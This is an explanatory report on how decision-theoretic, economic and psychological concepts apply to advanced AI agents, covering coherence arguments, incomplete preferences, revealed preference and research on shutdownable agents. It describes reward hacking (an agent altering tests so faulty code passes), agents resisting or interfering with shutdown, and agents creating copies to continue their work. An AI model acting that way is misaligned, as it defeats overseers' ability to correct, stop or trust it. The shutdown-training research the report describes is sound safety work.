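# Which concepts from decision theory, economics and psychology apply to advanced AI agents

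## What it means to carry a concept over to AI agents

Decision theory, economics and psychology all study how agents choose. Decision theorists work out what someone should do when the outcome is uncertain, economists model how people and firms buy, hire and compete, and psychologists measure how rewards and punishments change behaviour. These fields have mostly studied people, organisations and laboratory animals. Since about 2007, artificial intelligence (AI) safety researchers have applied their results to machines, at first to predict how systems far more capable than any that existed then would behave.

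This report is about advanced agents, which are AI systems that pursue goals over many steps and match or exceed people in the domains that matter to the argument. The term is deliberately loose. *Advanced agent properties*, an entry in Arbital, an online reference work on AI safety, gives no necessary and sufficient conditions because a system could become powerful enough to matter in several ways. In *Sufficiently advanced Artificial Intelligence*, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky (2017) makes the threshold depend on the problem under discussion. For example, before a system would try to stop people from switching it off, it must know that it has an off switch and that pressing it would keep the system from its goals.

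### Utility, expected utility and proxies

A utility function assigns numbers to outcomes so as to represent an agent's preferences, with higher numbers for the outcomes it prefers. The expected utility of an action is the average utility of its outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. The philosopher Adam Bales (2023), in *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?*, gives the formula:

EU(a) = Σ Cr(s) × U(sₐ)

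The sum runs over the possible states of the world, s. Cr(s) is the agent's credence in s, meaning its degree of belief expressed as a probability, and U(sₐ) is the utility of the outcome if the agent does a in s.

Suppose a company asks an AI agent to repair a faulty payroll program. The company assigns a utility of 10 to a working program, 0 to one that is still visibly broken, and −10 to one that looks repaired and is not. The agent can rewrite the faulty part, which succeeds with probability 0.8 and otherwise leaves the program visibly broken. The expected utility of rewriting is 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 0 = 8. The agent can also alter the company's tests so that the faulty program passes them, which yields −10 for certain. By the company's utility function, rewriting is much the better choice. (The scale is arbitrary: doubling every utility and adding 5 gives 21 and −15, and the ranking stays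 the same.)

Suppose the company judges the work by the percentage of tests passed. A successful rewrite scores 100 and a failed one might score 50, so with an 80% chance of success, rewriting has an expected score of 90. Altering the tests always scores 100. The test score is a proxy, a measurable quantity that someone optimises in place of the goal it stands for. Here, altering the tests gives the higher expected score, but rewriting better serves the goal. An agent that alters the tests is reward hacking, which means scoring well without doing what the score was meant to measure. The company is the agent's principal, the party for whom it is supposed to act.

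The claim that an agent maximises expected utility can mean two things. The agent may store explicit utilities and probabilities and calculate expected utility from them. Or its choices may fit some utility function that an observer could write down, without the agent doing any such calculation. Economists usually mean the second, and they call the ordering they infer from choices a revealed preference. Bales also adopts this weaker reading, because predicting a system requires only that its behaviour fit a utility function.

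### How the borrowing began

In *The Nature of Self-Improving Artificial Intelligence*, the computer scientist Steve Omohundro (2007) made the connection with economics explicit, claiming that systems able to improve themselves would converge on the design of the rational agent in John von Neumann's work on microeconomics. Von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern had published their theory of rational choice in 1944, for cases with known probabilities such as roulette. Leonard Savage in 1954, and Francis Anscombe and Robert Aumann in 1963, extended it to cases such as horse races, where bettors have to supply their own probabilities. Omohundro (2007) described the resulting procedure in a lecture that October, *Stanford Computer Systems Colloquium Talk*. The agent lists its possible actions, uses its beliefs to work out the likely consequences of each, and takes the action with the highest expected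 utility. It then observes what happens and updates its beliefs by Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising probabilities given new evidence.

One of his examples in that lecture is dividing memory between two programs to minimise their total running time, T₁(x) + T₂(S − x), where S is the total memory, x is the first program's share, and T₁ and T₂ are the two running times. Setting the derivative to zero gives T₁′(x) = T₂′(S − x), so at the best division a little more memory would speed up both programs equally. If one program gained more, moving memory to it would reduce the total time. The same condition holds for a shopper who divides a budget between two goods. The derivation assumes that memory can be divided finely and that each program gains less from extra memory the more it has, and neither assumption is specific to humans.

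Omohundro (2008), in *The basic AI drives*, drew more worrying conclusions, among them that systems with harmless-looking goals would tend to protect themselves and acquire resources. These are instrumental goals, sought because they help to reach other goals. Late in the same year, the economist Robin Hanson and Yudkowsky debated the future of AI online, particularly how far generally intelligent systems could improve their own capabilities. Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, then argued that almost any level of intelligence could in principle be combined with almost any final goal. We therefore cannot assume that a machine has human motives, though Bostrom thought that some of its behaviour could still be predicted from what is useful for nearly any goal. These were verbal arguments, supported by imagined cases. Yudkowsky also developed Omohundro's suggestion into a general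 argument, which Bales reconstructs, that sufficiently capable systems will behave as maximisers of expected utility.

The idea reached a much wider scientific readership in 2015, when the computer scientists David Parkes and Michael Wellman published *Economic reasoning and artificial intelligence* in *Science*. They described AI research as an attempt to build a synthetic version of *homo economicus*, the perfectly rational agent of neoclassical economics, and called this version *machina economicus*. They were concerned more with design than with danger, and asked what rules should govern markets in which AI systems deal with one another, if those systems come close enough to rationality for the description to be useful. In an interview with Harvard's engineering school, Parkes said that AI and economics already shared a language of utility and probability.

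### Why the theory seemed to suit machines better than people

*Homo economicus* has never described people well. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) reviews evidence from psychology that people settle for good enough, weigh losses more heavily than gains, and change their answers when someone rewords the question. Many everyday decisions are also too complex to solve optimally, so people rely on rules of thumb.

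Omohundro (2007), in *Transcript of Singularity Summit Talk*, predicted that classical economic theory would describe AI systems much better than it describes people. Part of his reasoning was that evolution removes irrational behaviour only in situations that arise. He recalled a male bird, from a species that had not evolved around shiny car bumpers, that mistook its reflection in one for a rival and flew at it for hours, then came back every day for a month. He argued that a self-improving system could find and fix such weaknesses before they caused harm. The theory also separates an agent's goals from its beliefs, which an engineer can do in a program but nobody can do in a brain.

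That reasoning depends on a particular kind of machine. Omohundro was describing systems that have formal models of their own code and can rewrite any part of it, and he told his Stanford audience that none existed. He also conceded that the procedure was hard to carry out in practice. A computer, like a person, doesn't have time to evaluate every consequence of every action. *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics*, an early paper on the goals of advanced AI, narrows the subject further. A footnote sets aside the reward-trained agents of the time in favour of a future design with a utility function over states of affairs, but AI developers have since pursued other designs.

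### How developers build a language-model agent

A language-model agent is a large language model connected to tools and trained or prompted to carry out tasks. Its development begins with pretraining, in which a neural network processes a very large amount of text and, at each point, outputs a probability for every word or word fragment that could come next. The training program then adjusts the network's internal numbers to raise the probability of the one that actually came next. After many repetitions, the model can continue a contract, a proof or a quarrel between two people, writing both sides.

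In the next stage, training with rewards, the model attempts tasks, a scoring procedure gives each attempt a number called the reward, and the training process adjusts the model to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. An automatic check can supply the reward for a mathematics problem or a piece of code. Where quality is a matter of judgment, developers collect people's comparisons between pairs of answers and train a separate reward model to predict which answer people prefer. The reward model's score serves as a proxy for their judgment. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues observe that this practice assumes that a reward function can represent human preferences, and therefore that those preferences are stable and that people can rank any two options. According to heise online's *AI Safety Report 2026*, a news article on that year's International AI Safety Report, improvements increasingly come from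 refinement after pretraining.

Finally, developers connect the model to tools. The model writes a request, for instance to run a command or search the web. Another program executes the request and adds the result to the model's input. The model then produces its next step, and the cycle repeats until the task ends.

Nobody has to write down a utility function over states of the world in this process. The reward is used to train the agent, which ordinarily receives none once it is deployed. Anyone who wants to treat such an agent as a maximiser of expected utility must either infer a utility function from its behaviour or show that training produced something that functions as one.

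### Theorems and the premises that connect them to a machine

A theorem about rational agents is a conditional statement: if an agent's preferences meet certain conditions, its behaviour has a certain form. The proof holds equally for a gambler, a firm or a robot, but it does not establish that any of them meets the conditions.

Bales's reconstruction of the argument from Omohundro and Yudkowsky keeps the two apart. The mathematical part is a representation theorem, by which any agent whose preferences satisfy four axioms will act as if it maximised expected utility. To reach a prediction about AI, Bales adds three premises:

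- someone could lead an agent that violates the axioms through a series of trades into a guaranteed loss;
- advanced AI systems will not be open to exploitation of this kind;
- knowing that a system behaves as if it maximised expected utility helps people to predict what it will do.

The first of these premises is the core of a coherence argument, an argument that an agent can end up with choices that are worse by its own standards if it does not maximise expected utility. A critic can accept the theorem's proof and still reject any of the three premises.

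A system whose flawed preferences put it at real risk of loss may still not change them. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* (2021) lists roughly what else must be true for it to do so. The system must be able to detect the flaw, the likely loss must be large enough to deserve attention, the prospect of loss must motivate the system to become more consistent, and the system must be able to alter its own preferences. Whether a system meets these conditions depends on how it works and where it operates, so finding out requires evidence about that system.

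### What the classical models take for granted

Other premises are true of nearly everyone economists and psychologists have studied, so they are rarely stated and harder to notice.

One assumption is that preferences stay fixed, at least for the length of the analysis. This is only roughly true of people. Developers can change an AI system's dispositions by retraining it, and a user can change its behaviour considerably with a paragraph of instructions. Bostrom also describes circumstances in which an agent might revise its own final goals. It could adopt keeping promises as a goal to win the trust of trading partners, or discard part of its utility function if storing that part takes more resources than it is ever likely to justify.

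People's thoughts are private, so many models of bargaining and contracts assume that one party has private information. For example, a buyer may know what a deal is worth to her when the seller does not, or an employer may see a worker's results but not how hard he tried. An AI system's developers have all of its weights, and they can run it a thousand times on the same input and record its internal activity. They cannot yet fully explain its reasoning from those records, so it is still partly private, though less so than a person's.

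A person also has one body and one continuous life, so it is clear who is being threatened, whose reputation is at stake and what it means to survive. This is less clear for software, which can run in many places at once. Bostrom suggests that agents able to duplicate themselves or move between machines need not care much whether a particular copy survives, and that it may sometimes make more sense to count such agents by their final goals than by their bodies. Before applying a model of a single decision-maker, an analyst has to decide whether the agent is one running copy, all the copies together, or the AI model they come from.

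The remaining two features concern work. Pay influences employees because they need wages to live on and would often rather be doing something else. An AI system's owner pays for the electricity and computer time it needs, so a bonus can influence the system only if it has some goal that money would serve. The supply of human workers is also limited and grows slowly, because a new worker takes about twenty years to raise and educate. Another copy of an existing model requires only the hardware to run it, so the supply of AI labour is limited by chips and power stations.

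### Three possible verdicts

A result from decision theory, economics or psychology can carry over to AI agents in three ways. It carries over unchanged if it holds for AI agents and its terms keep their meaning. It carries over reinterpreted if the mathematics holds but a term or premise has to refer to something different. It carries over conditionally if it applies only given a further premise, which someone has to show is true of the AI system in question.

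A road haulage firm that buys a cargo ship will meet all three. The firm adds up the weights of the crates to get the weight of the load, both on land and at sea, so that rule carries over unchanged.

A car's driver can estimate journey time by dividing the distance by the speed on the dial. A ship's log, however, may measure speed through the water. If the log reads 10 knots and the ship faces a 2-knot current, a voyage of 80 nautical miles takes ten hours instead of eight. The rule carries over to ships if "speed" is reinterpreted as speed over the ground.

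The firm has also always assumed that the shortest route burns the least fuel. This rule carries over to the sea conditionally. It is true if wind and current are much the same on every route, so someone has to check the charts and the forecast before relying on it for a given voyage.

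## Expected utility and the coherence arguments

The representation theorem in Bales's reconstruction comes from von Neumann and Morgenstern's 1944 work. It concerns an agent's preferences between lotteries, which yield outcomes with known probabilities. An outcome that is certain counts as a lottery with only one prize. X ≽ Y means that the agent likes X at least as much as Y. The agent strictly prefers X to Y, written X ≻ Y, if X ≽ Y holds and Y ≽ X does not. It is indifferent, written X ~ Y, if both hold. The lottery pX + (1 − p)Z gives X with probability p and Z otherwise.

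The theorem has four axioms:

- Completeness: for any X and Y, X ≽ Y or Y ≽ X. The agent can compare any two lotteries.
- Transitivity: if X ≽ Y and Y ≽ Z, then X ≽ Z.
- Independence: if X ≻ Y, then pX + (1 − p)Z ≻ pY + (1 − p)Z, for any Z and any p strictly between 0 and 1. Mixing the same third prize into both lotteries does not change which one the agent prefers.
- Continuity: if X ≻ Y ≻ Z, then there are probabilities p and q, strictly between 0 and 1, such that pX + (1 − p)Z ≻ Y and Y ≻ qX + (1 − q)Z. The agent will risk getting Z for the sake of X if the risk is small enough, and will refuse if it is large enough.

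An agent's preferences satisfy all four axioms if and only if there is a utility function for which X ≽ Y exactly when EU(X) ≥ EU(Y). Such an agent behaves as if it were maximising expected utility, whatever it wants. None of the axioms is about losing money or being exploited, so anyone who expects AI systems to satisfy them needs a further argument.

### Money pumps

That argument usually begins with a money pump, a series of trades in which an agent loses money and gets nothing in return. In *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* (2017), Yudkowsky imagines someone who prefers onions to pineapple on a pizza, pineapple to mushrooms, and mushrooms to onions. No utility function fits these preferences, because the utility of onions would have to be higher than itself.

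The diner is about to receive a slice with mushrooms and pays a penny to have pineapple instead. The cook then offers to swap the pineapple for onions, and then the onions for mushrooms, both at no charge. The diner accepts each time and now has the original slice and one penny less. If the cook charged a penny for every swap, each round would cost three pennies and a hundred rounds would cost $3. The diner has followed a dominated strategy, meaning that some other available strategy is better in a respect the agent cares about and worse in none. Here, the better strategy was to keep the first slice.

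Yudkowsky treats violations of independence in the same way, using an adapted version of a choice problem called the Allais paradox. Most people prefer a certain $1 million to a 90% chance of $5 million. Most also prefer a 45% chance of $5 million to a 50% chance of $1 million. If $0 has a utility of 0, preferring the certain million requires U($1m) > 0.9 × U($5m). Preferring the 45% chance requires 0.45 × U($5m) > 0.5 × U($1m), and doubling both sides gives 0.9 × U($5m) > U($1m), which contradicts the first inequality.

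To exploit this, someone sets a switch to A and announces a coin toss. If the coin lands heads, the player gets nothing. If it lands tails, position A pays $1 million for certain and position B gives a 90% chance of $5 million. Before the toss, A gives a 50% chance of $1 million and B a 45% chance of $5 million, so the player pays a penny to move the switch to B. If the coin then lands tails, the player prefers the certain million and pays another penny to move the switch back. Either way, the player would have done better to leave the switch at A.

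Both victims are short-sighted. If the diner knew all three offers in advance, they could work out that accepting onions would lead to mushrooms and stop at pineapple, having spent a penny on a slice they preferred to the original. An agent's foresight therefore affects whether a given money pump works on it.

### The argument about AI

Applied to AI, the coherence argument runs as follows:

1. An agent that cannot be represented as maximising expected utility is liable to pursue dominated strategies.
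2. Sufficiently advanced agents will not pursue dominated strategies.
3. Therefore, sufficiently advanced agents can be represented as maximising expected utility.

Authors who accept the conclusion often go on to predict that such agents will acquire resources and resist being switched off.

Yudkowsky's version of the coherence argument applies even if nobody follows an AI system around offering it bad trades. He describes a hospital administrator with a budget of $100 million who wants only to save as many lives as possible. Suppose the administrator spends $1 million on a liver transplant that saves one child, and turns down a $100,000 dialysis machine that would save three people. Buying the machine instead would save two more lives and leave $900,000 over. He can save more lives by switching like this whenever he pays more per life for one option than he would have paid for another he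 refused, provided that the options are small compared with the budget. An administrator who saves as many lives as possible therefore behaves as if he had set a consistent price on a life, even if the idea appals him.

A similar argument applies to probabilities. Someone who thinks a coin has a 60% chance of heads and a 70% chance of tails will value a promise of 0.8 apples whichever way it lands at 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.8 = 1.04 apples, so they will give up a whole apple to get 0.8.

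Yudkowsky's case rests on how many such arguments start from different kinds of waste and lead to the same combination of probabilities and utilities. He knows of no rival theory with comparable support. He does not regard his examples as proofs, and points to the complete class theorem of the statistician Abraham Wald for a proof. He accepts that perfect coherence takes too much computation. But he argues that if a system is much more capable than we are, its remaining mistakes will be too subtle for us to spot, so it will look coherent to us. On this reading, the argument gives people a default way to predict such a system.

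### Thornley's objection

The philosopher Elliott Thornley argued in 2023 that no theorem supports premise 1, the claim that agents which do not maximise expected utility are liable to pursue dominated strategies. He reviewed the results that AI safety authors had cited. The theorems of von Neumann and Morgenstern, of Savage, and of Ethan Bolker and Richard Jeffrey derive a utility function from axioms and do not concern dominated strategies. Dutch book arguments, which are about combinations of bets that guarantee a loss, constrain an agent's beliefs but not its preferences. Wald's theorem concerns dominated strategies, but it assumes that the agent's preferences are complete and transitive. Omohundro had claimed in 2007 to derive expected utility from the avoidance of vulnerabilities alone, but according to Thornley, he overlooked completeness.

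An agent's preferences can be incomplete even though it has to do something when offered two options. It can lack a preference between them because it is indifferent or because it has a preferential gap. Thornley's example is a choice between a Fabergé egg and a long-lost wedding album. If you are indifferent, adding a dollar to the egg will make you prefer the egg. If you still prefer neither, you have a preferential gap, and your preferences are incomplete.

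Let A be the egg, A+ the egg with a dollar, and B the album. The agent prefers A+ to A and cannot compare B with either. No utility function represents these preferences. To leave the agent without a preference, B would need the same utility as both A and A+, but A+ has a higher utility than A.

This agent looks easy to exploit. It starts with A+, and someone offers it B in exchange. The agent has no preference against B, so it may accept. Someone then offers it A for B, and it may accept that too. If it makes both trades, it ends up with only the egg, although it could have kept the dollar too.

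Thornley proposes preventing the loss with a rule that the agent never choose an option it considers strictly worse than one it has already turned down. The agent turned down A+ when it took B, and A is worse than A+, so it must now refuse A and keep B. Refusing A doesn't go against its preferences, because it never preferred A to B. It finishes with the album, which it does not consider worse than what it had at the start.

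The rule never forces an agent to act against its preferences if the agent's strict preferences are transitive, it knows what offers are coming, and it can reason backwards from later choices to earlier ones. To prove this, suppose that such an agent has turned down X and now has to choose between Y and Z. It prefers Y to Z, but the rule forbids Y because Y is worse than X. By transitivity, Z is also worse than X. An agent that looked ahead would not have turned X down to be left with two worse options.

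Johan Gustafsson published money-pump arguments for all four axioms in 2022, but his arguments for transitivity, independence and continuity assume completeness. If an agent can have incomplete preferences without being exploited, those arguments do not apply to it.

### Replies to the objection

Yudkowsky replied that an agent with no preference between two goods would not object to swapping them, so a trader could use each such gap in its preferences to complete a money pump. He argued that this would establish completeness and transitivity, and that the complete class theorem would then supply the rest of the argument for expected utility maximization. His reply does not address Thornley's rule, under which the agent does object to some swaps.

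The theorem cannot fill the gap, because its proof needs a single number for the value of each outcome. Suppose an agent can stake $1 on a coin toss and collect $3 if it wins. Betting on heads gains $2 if the coin lands heads and loses $1 if it lands tails, written (2, −1). Betting on tails gives (−1, 2), and not betting gives (0, 0). If the agent picks heads or tails with equal probability, its average is (0.5, 0.5), which beats not betting whichever way the coin lands. Once an agent can randomise like this, every undominated strategy lies on the outer edge of the set of available points. A straight line that touches the edge at the strategy's point gives a weight to each state of the coin, and the strategy maximises expected utility when these weights are used as probabilities. Here the edge runs from (2, −1) to (−1, 2), so the weights are equal, as for a fair coin. An agent that cannot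 compare the egg with the album does not supply the numbers needed to plot such points, so the proof does not apply to it.

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, agreed that Wald's theorem supports premise 1 only for agents with complete and transitive preferences. He thought that authors had merely left out this condition when putting the mathematics into English. Thornley answered that completeness is a large part of what the coherence argument is supposed to establish. Thornley is right, because a theorem that assumes complete preferences cannot settle whether AI systems will have them.

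Other critics argued that an agent following Thornley's rule behaves as if its preferences were complete. Once it has given up A+ for B, it refuses A just as it would if it ranked B above A, and each such refusal settles another comparison. An agent that cannot foresee its offers might have to settle many comparisons in advance to avoid losses. Thornley replied that unforeseen offers can leave agents with complete preferences worse off too. He accepted that an agent with one gap in its preferences is very close to a maximiser, but said that an agent can have many gaps and may then behave quite differently. He later became less sure that advanced agents will know their offers in advance, and accepted that this may be a reason to expect them to have transitive preferences.

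The critics are persuasive about a single series of trades, but an agent with a preferential gap behaves differently from a utility maximiser when it starts afresh each time. A maximiser that sometimes picks A over B and sometimes B over A must be indifferent between them, so it will always pick A+, a slightly better version of A, over B. An agent with a preferential gap between A and B will still sometimes pick B over A+. We could describe this agent as drawing a new utility function at random on each occasion, but its behaviour still differs from that of an agent with one fixed utility function.

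Thornley accepts that conventional training may produce expected utility maximisers, and that other agents can be dangerous too. He does not predict that advanced agents will have incomplete preferences.

### Does every agent maximise something?

Shah has a separate objection, which would apply even if every advanced agent had complete preferences. As AI Impacts summarises it, any behaviour is consistent with maximising some utility function. For example, a robot that lies on the floor and twitches is maximising a utility function that assigns 1 to the exact history of twitches it produces and 0 to every other history. We can defend the pizza customer in the same way, by supposing that they wanted that particular sequence of swaps and got it for a penny.

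The theorem therefore predicts nothing until someone restricts what counts as an outcome. If outcomes consist only of the slice and the money the diner ends up with, the theorem rules out going in circles. An analyst who defines outcomes for an AI system as amounts of money or energy, or as the state of the world a year from now, is making a substantial assumption about what the system cares about. Shah thinks a case for AI risk needs a separate argument that AI systems will pursue goals in the ordinary sense.

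AI Impacts doubts that a real system would become coherent by adopting a bizarre utility function. Suppose an agent sometimes treats a red ball as worth ten blue balls and sometimes as worth fifteen. If it becomes coherent, it is more likely to settle on twelve than to start wanting a particular sequence of purchases. Becoming coherent should also make it more effective, just as a company that keeps changing chief executives would get further by sticking with one. This seems plausible, but it shows only that there is pressure towards coherence. AI Impacts leaves open how strong that pressure is, and how closely the choices of existing language models fit a utility function has to be measured.

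### Using incomplete preferences to allow shutdown

Thornley also sees a practical use for incomplete preferences. The philosopher David Thorstad sets out Thornley's 2024 theorem in *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026). The theorem concerns an agent that can leave its shutdown button alone, try to prevent people from pressing it, or try to get it pressed. Thornley makes six assumptions, including that the agent's preferences are transitive and that it does not mind tampering with the button as such. Under these assumptions, the agent will reliably try to prevent shutdown if it prefers what it expects to happen if it keeps running, and will try to cause shutdown if it prefers what it expects to happen afterwards.

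For example, suppose an agent expects a utility of 10 if it keeps running and 4 if it is shut down. If it leaves the button alone, the chance of shutdown is 50% and its expected utility is 7. If it interferes, the chance falls to 10% and its expected utility rises to 9.4. Its designers could try to make it indifferent by giving both outcomes a utility of 10. But any small improvement in its prospects would give it a reason to interfere again. A preferential gap can persist despite small improvements, just as the extra dollar did not settle the choice between the egg and the album.

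In *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, Thornley (2025) therefore proposes training agents to have Preferences Only Between Same-Length Trajectories, or POST. A trajectory is everything that happens in the agent's run until shutdown. Between two five-step trajectories, the agent may prefer the one in which it collects more coins. But it has no preference between a five-step trajectory and a two-step one, however many coins it collects in each. In the earlier example, A+ and A would be trajectories of the same length, and B would be longer or shorter.

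Thornley proves that POST and some further conditions imply what he calls Neutrality+. The agent maximises expected utility but ignores the effect of its actions on how long it is likely to run. The following invented figures show the difference:

| Action | Chance of early shutdown | Score if early | Score if late | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave shutdown alone | 50% | 6 | 10 | 8.0 |
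| Pay to delay shutdown | 10% | 5 | 9 | 8.6 |

An ordinary maximiser chooses to delay shutdown. A neutral agent refuses the delay, because it treats the chance of early shutdown as fixed whichever option it chooses. If that chance is 50%, its expected score is 7 with the delay and 8 without it. Refusing is also better at any other fixed chance, because it scores higher whether shutdown comes early or late.

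Researchers train this behaviour by running the agent through the same situation many times and reducing the reward when it repeats a trajectory length. In one experiment the discount factor was 0.8. If the agent had chosen long runs three more times than short ones, another long run would earn about half (0.8³) the reward of an equally good short run. The agent does best by varying the length at random and performing as well as it can at whichever length it picks.

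*Towards Shutdownable Agents via Stochastic Choice* (Thornley et al.) first tested the method on simple agents that collected coins in gridworlds, small maps divided into squares. *Towards Shutdownable Agents* (Cullen, Garland and colleagues, 2026) then trained neural networks with two standard algorithms and tested them on new maps. Its measure of neutrality is 1 if an agent splits its choices evenly between two lengths and 0 if it always picks the same one. The agents trained for neutrality scored 0.75 and 0.77, while those trained conventionally scored 0. The neutral agents also collected a larger share of the coins available at their chosen length, 74% against 67% and 64% for the conventional agents. The researchers had not expected this, and suspect that random choices stopped the agents from fitting too closely to the training maps.

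The team's later write-up, also called *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, reports the latest results, which concern two small language models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B. The researchers trained the models on 2,048 multiple-choice prompts, then gave them 500 prompts of a new kind, in which a model could choose an option that made a later shutdown more likely. This option raised the expected score but lowered the score at each length, as in the table above. After training, Qwen's average probability of choosing it fell from 0.62 to 0.30, and Llama's fell from 0.42 to 0.23. For both models, it was the most likely answer on more than half of the prompts before training and on fewer than 1% afterwards.

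These are large changes on a type of question that did not appear in training. However, a fully neutral agent would never accept a lower score to influence its shutdown, and the trained models still assigned substantial probability to doing so. Llama also overgeneralized and became less likely to influence shutdown even when doing so would have improved its score at each length. Qwen did not. Choosing among options with stated scores is also much easier than carrying out a long task in which the agent has to notice that an action would delay its shutdown.

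Thorstad objects that neutral agents give up too much performance. In one gridworld, a run lasts two steps unless the agent presses a button that adds three more. A conventional agent tends to press it and collect both coins. A neutral agent presses it only half the time, even if the longer run offers a hundred coins. Both agents can get the maximum usefulness score, because Cullen and colleagues compare each agent with the best possible performance at the length it chose. They acknowledge that this differs from usefulness in the everyday sense. Thornley answers that an agent satisfying Neutrality+ acts like one that is certain it cannot affect how long it runs, and can still do useful work. That may hold for many tasks, but it is less convincing for a month-long monitoring job, where we would want the agent to try to keep its own process from crashing.

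Thorstad also doubts that the 2024 theorem shows shutdown to be as difficult as the theorem suggests, because the agent in it is never asked to stop. A request is evidence that continuing would do harm, which is the effect that the off-switch game models. An agent that cares what people want may also prefer to comply once asked. Thorstad compares it to his dog, which would rather eat what it finds on a walk but drops it when told to. This argument depends on the agent caring what people want, whereas POST is meant as a backstop for agents that do not. Cullen and colleagues suggest that POST may be easier to instil reliably than good values, because a training program can directly measure how long a run lasts, but they have not yet tested this.

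*Towards Shutdownable Agents* acknowledges that POST alone does not stop even a reliably neutral agent from creating other agents to continue its work. Exact copies would also be neutral, and the original would not go to extra trouble to hide what it was doing, so people would be more likely to notice.

The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem applies to an AI system only if the system's preferences are complete and satisfy the other three axioms. It yields predictions only once we have specified the outcomes those preferences concern. We have to establish both for each system. Showing that a system avoids dominated strategies does not establish that its preferences are complete, because an agent with incomplete preferences can avoid them too.

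## Revealed preference: reading values from choices

Economists can test whether an agent's choices fit a utility function. In 1938, Paul Samuelson proposed that economics define preferences by choices, without reference to mental states. If a shopper buys one basket of goods when she could have afforded another, her purchase reveals a preference for the first.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences*, economists have largely not followed Samuelson in removing mental states from economics, and he may have changed his view. They kept his method of inferring preferences from choices, but they still disagree about what it measures. Dietrich and List (2012) contrast two positions in *Mentalism versus behaviourism in economics*. Behaviourists treat a preference as another way of describing what someone does. Mentalists, including Dietrich and List, treat it as a real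 phenomenon that nobody observes directly, much as physicists treat electrons.

### What consistent choices reveal

Suppose apples cost $1 and pears cost $2, and a shopper buys 2 apples and 4 pears for $10. The next week the prices are swapped, and she buys 4 apples and 2 pears, again for $10. Each week, the basket she didn't buy would have cost only $8, so her first purchase reveals that she strictly prefers the first basket, and her second reveals that she strictly prefers the second. No utility function that rises with the amount of fruit fits both purchases.

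The generalized axiom of revealed preference rules out cycles like this one, however many baskets they involve. The economist Sydney Afriat proved in 1967 that this is the only test a shopper has to pass. If her recorded purchases contain no such cycle, there is a continuous, strictly increasing utility function that she could have been maximising. Dziewulski, Lanier and Quah (2024), in *Revealed preference and revealed preference cycles*, show how to find one. A computer looks for a utility level uₜ and a positive number λₜ for each purchase t, such that for every pair of purchases s and t:

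uₛ ≤ uₜ + λₜ pₜ · (xₛ − xₜ)

Here xₜ is the basket she bought, pₜ is the list of prices she faced, and pₜ · (xₛ − xₜ) is the cost of basket s at those prices minus what she paid. Under the inequality, a basket can have a higher utility than the one she chose only if it would have cost more.

An economist can use such a function to rank baskets and predict purchases, but many different functions will usually fit. The theorem also assumes that the shopper wants more of the goods. Without this or a similar assumption, a function that gives every basket the same utility fits any purchases, for much the same reason that some utility function fits Shah's twitching robot. We can safely assume that shoppers want more fruit, but it is much harder to know what to assume when a machine is observing a person, or vice versa.

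### Inferring a person's goals

Inverse reinforcement learning searches for a reward function that explains observed behaviour, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning searches for behaviour that scores well on a given reward function. The aim is usually to build a machine that can help someone without copying everything they do. For example, a program that infers a driver's destination from his route can find a better route instead of repeating his wrong turns.

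The earliest methods looked for a reward function that made the observed behaviour optimal. Later ones usually allow for random mistakes, with the model that Zhi-Xuan and colleagues describe as the most common in AI alignment:

P(c) ∝ exp(β × EU(c))

The probability of a choice rises with its expected utility, and β measures how reliably a person picks the better option. If tea has a utility one unit higher than coffee for someone and β is 1, she will choose tea about 73% of the time. If β is 0, she chooses at random. But people also make the same mistakes repeatedly. A program that allowed only for random errors would infer that a patient who keeps forgetting his dental appointments does not want his teeth treated.

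In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) examine whether a machine could learn a person's goals and mistakes together. They describe a person by a reward function R and a planner p. The planner, which includes all the person's biases and errors, turns any reward function into behaviour. The machine observes only the resulting behaviour, p(R).

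For example, a commuter can take the bus or the train, and she always takes the bus. At least three explanations fit:

| What she wants | How she chooses | What she does | What a helpful machine would book |
|---|---|---|---|
| The bus | Takes what she likes most | Takes the bus | The bus |
| The train | Takes what she likes least | Takes the bus | The train |
| Neither in particular | Takes the bus whatever she wants | Takes the bus | Either |

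Watching her for another year or offering her new routes would not help. Let −p be the planner that responds to any reward function as p would respond to its negative. Then (−p)(−R) = p(R), so a person who wants the opposite and always chooses badly behaves the same way in every situation. Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the machine already knows what the person would do in every state. If the machine knows nothing about her planner, whatever it does, there is some reward function for which its loss is at least half the largest possible loss.

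Armstrong and Mindermann argue that preferring simpler explanations, as scientists often do, does not rule out the second explanation, absurd as it is. They measure an explanation's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that outputs it. Changing (p, R) to (−p, −R) adds only two minus signs, so the two are about equally simple. The third explanation is simpler than the true one, because it only has to list what she does, while a realistic account must also specify which of her actions are mistakes. This part of the argument is not fully formal, because program length depends on the programming language. Someone could invent a language in which the true explanation is very short, but they would already have to know that explanation to do so.

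The machine therefore needs some assumptions about what people want or how they go wrong. Armstrong and Mindermann point out that people often agree about when someone is being irrational, so they must share such assumptions. The commuter could tell the machine that she hates the train, but it would then have to assume that she means it. Developers can reasonably build in that assumption and many others. The theorem shows that a machine can't work out what people want from behaviour alone, but it leaves open how well a machine can do with good assumptions.

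### Confusing means with ends

A perfectly rational person's choices can also mislead a machine. In *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025) imagine that Alice chooses vegetables over ice cream. Her AI assistant should cook vegetables more often if she likes their taste, but look for healthier ice cream if she dislikes them and eats them for her health.

They show that even a slight confusion between the two can lead to the worst possible outcome. Their mathematical example has three states, which we can think of as working, packing a suitcase and being on holiday. Suppose a day of work has a reward of 0, a day of packing −1, and a day of holiday 100. Each working day, the agent's request for leave has a 1% chance of succeeding, which allows a day of packing and then a day of holiday before work starts again. The cycle takes 102 days on average and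 yields a total reward of 99, or about 0.97 a day.

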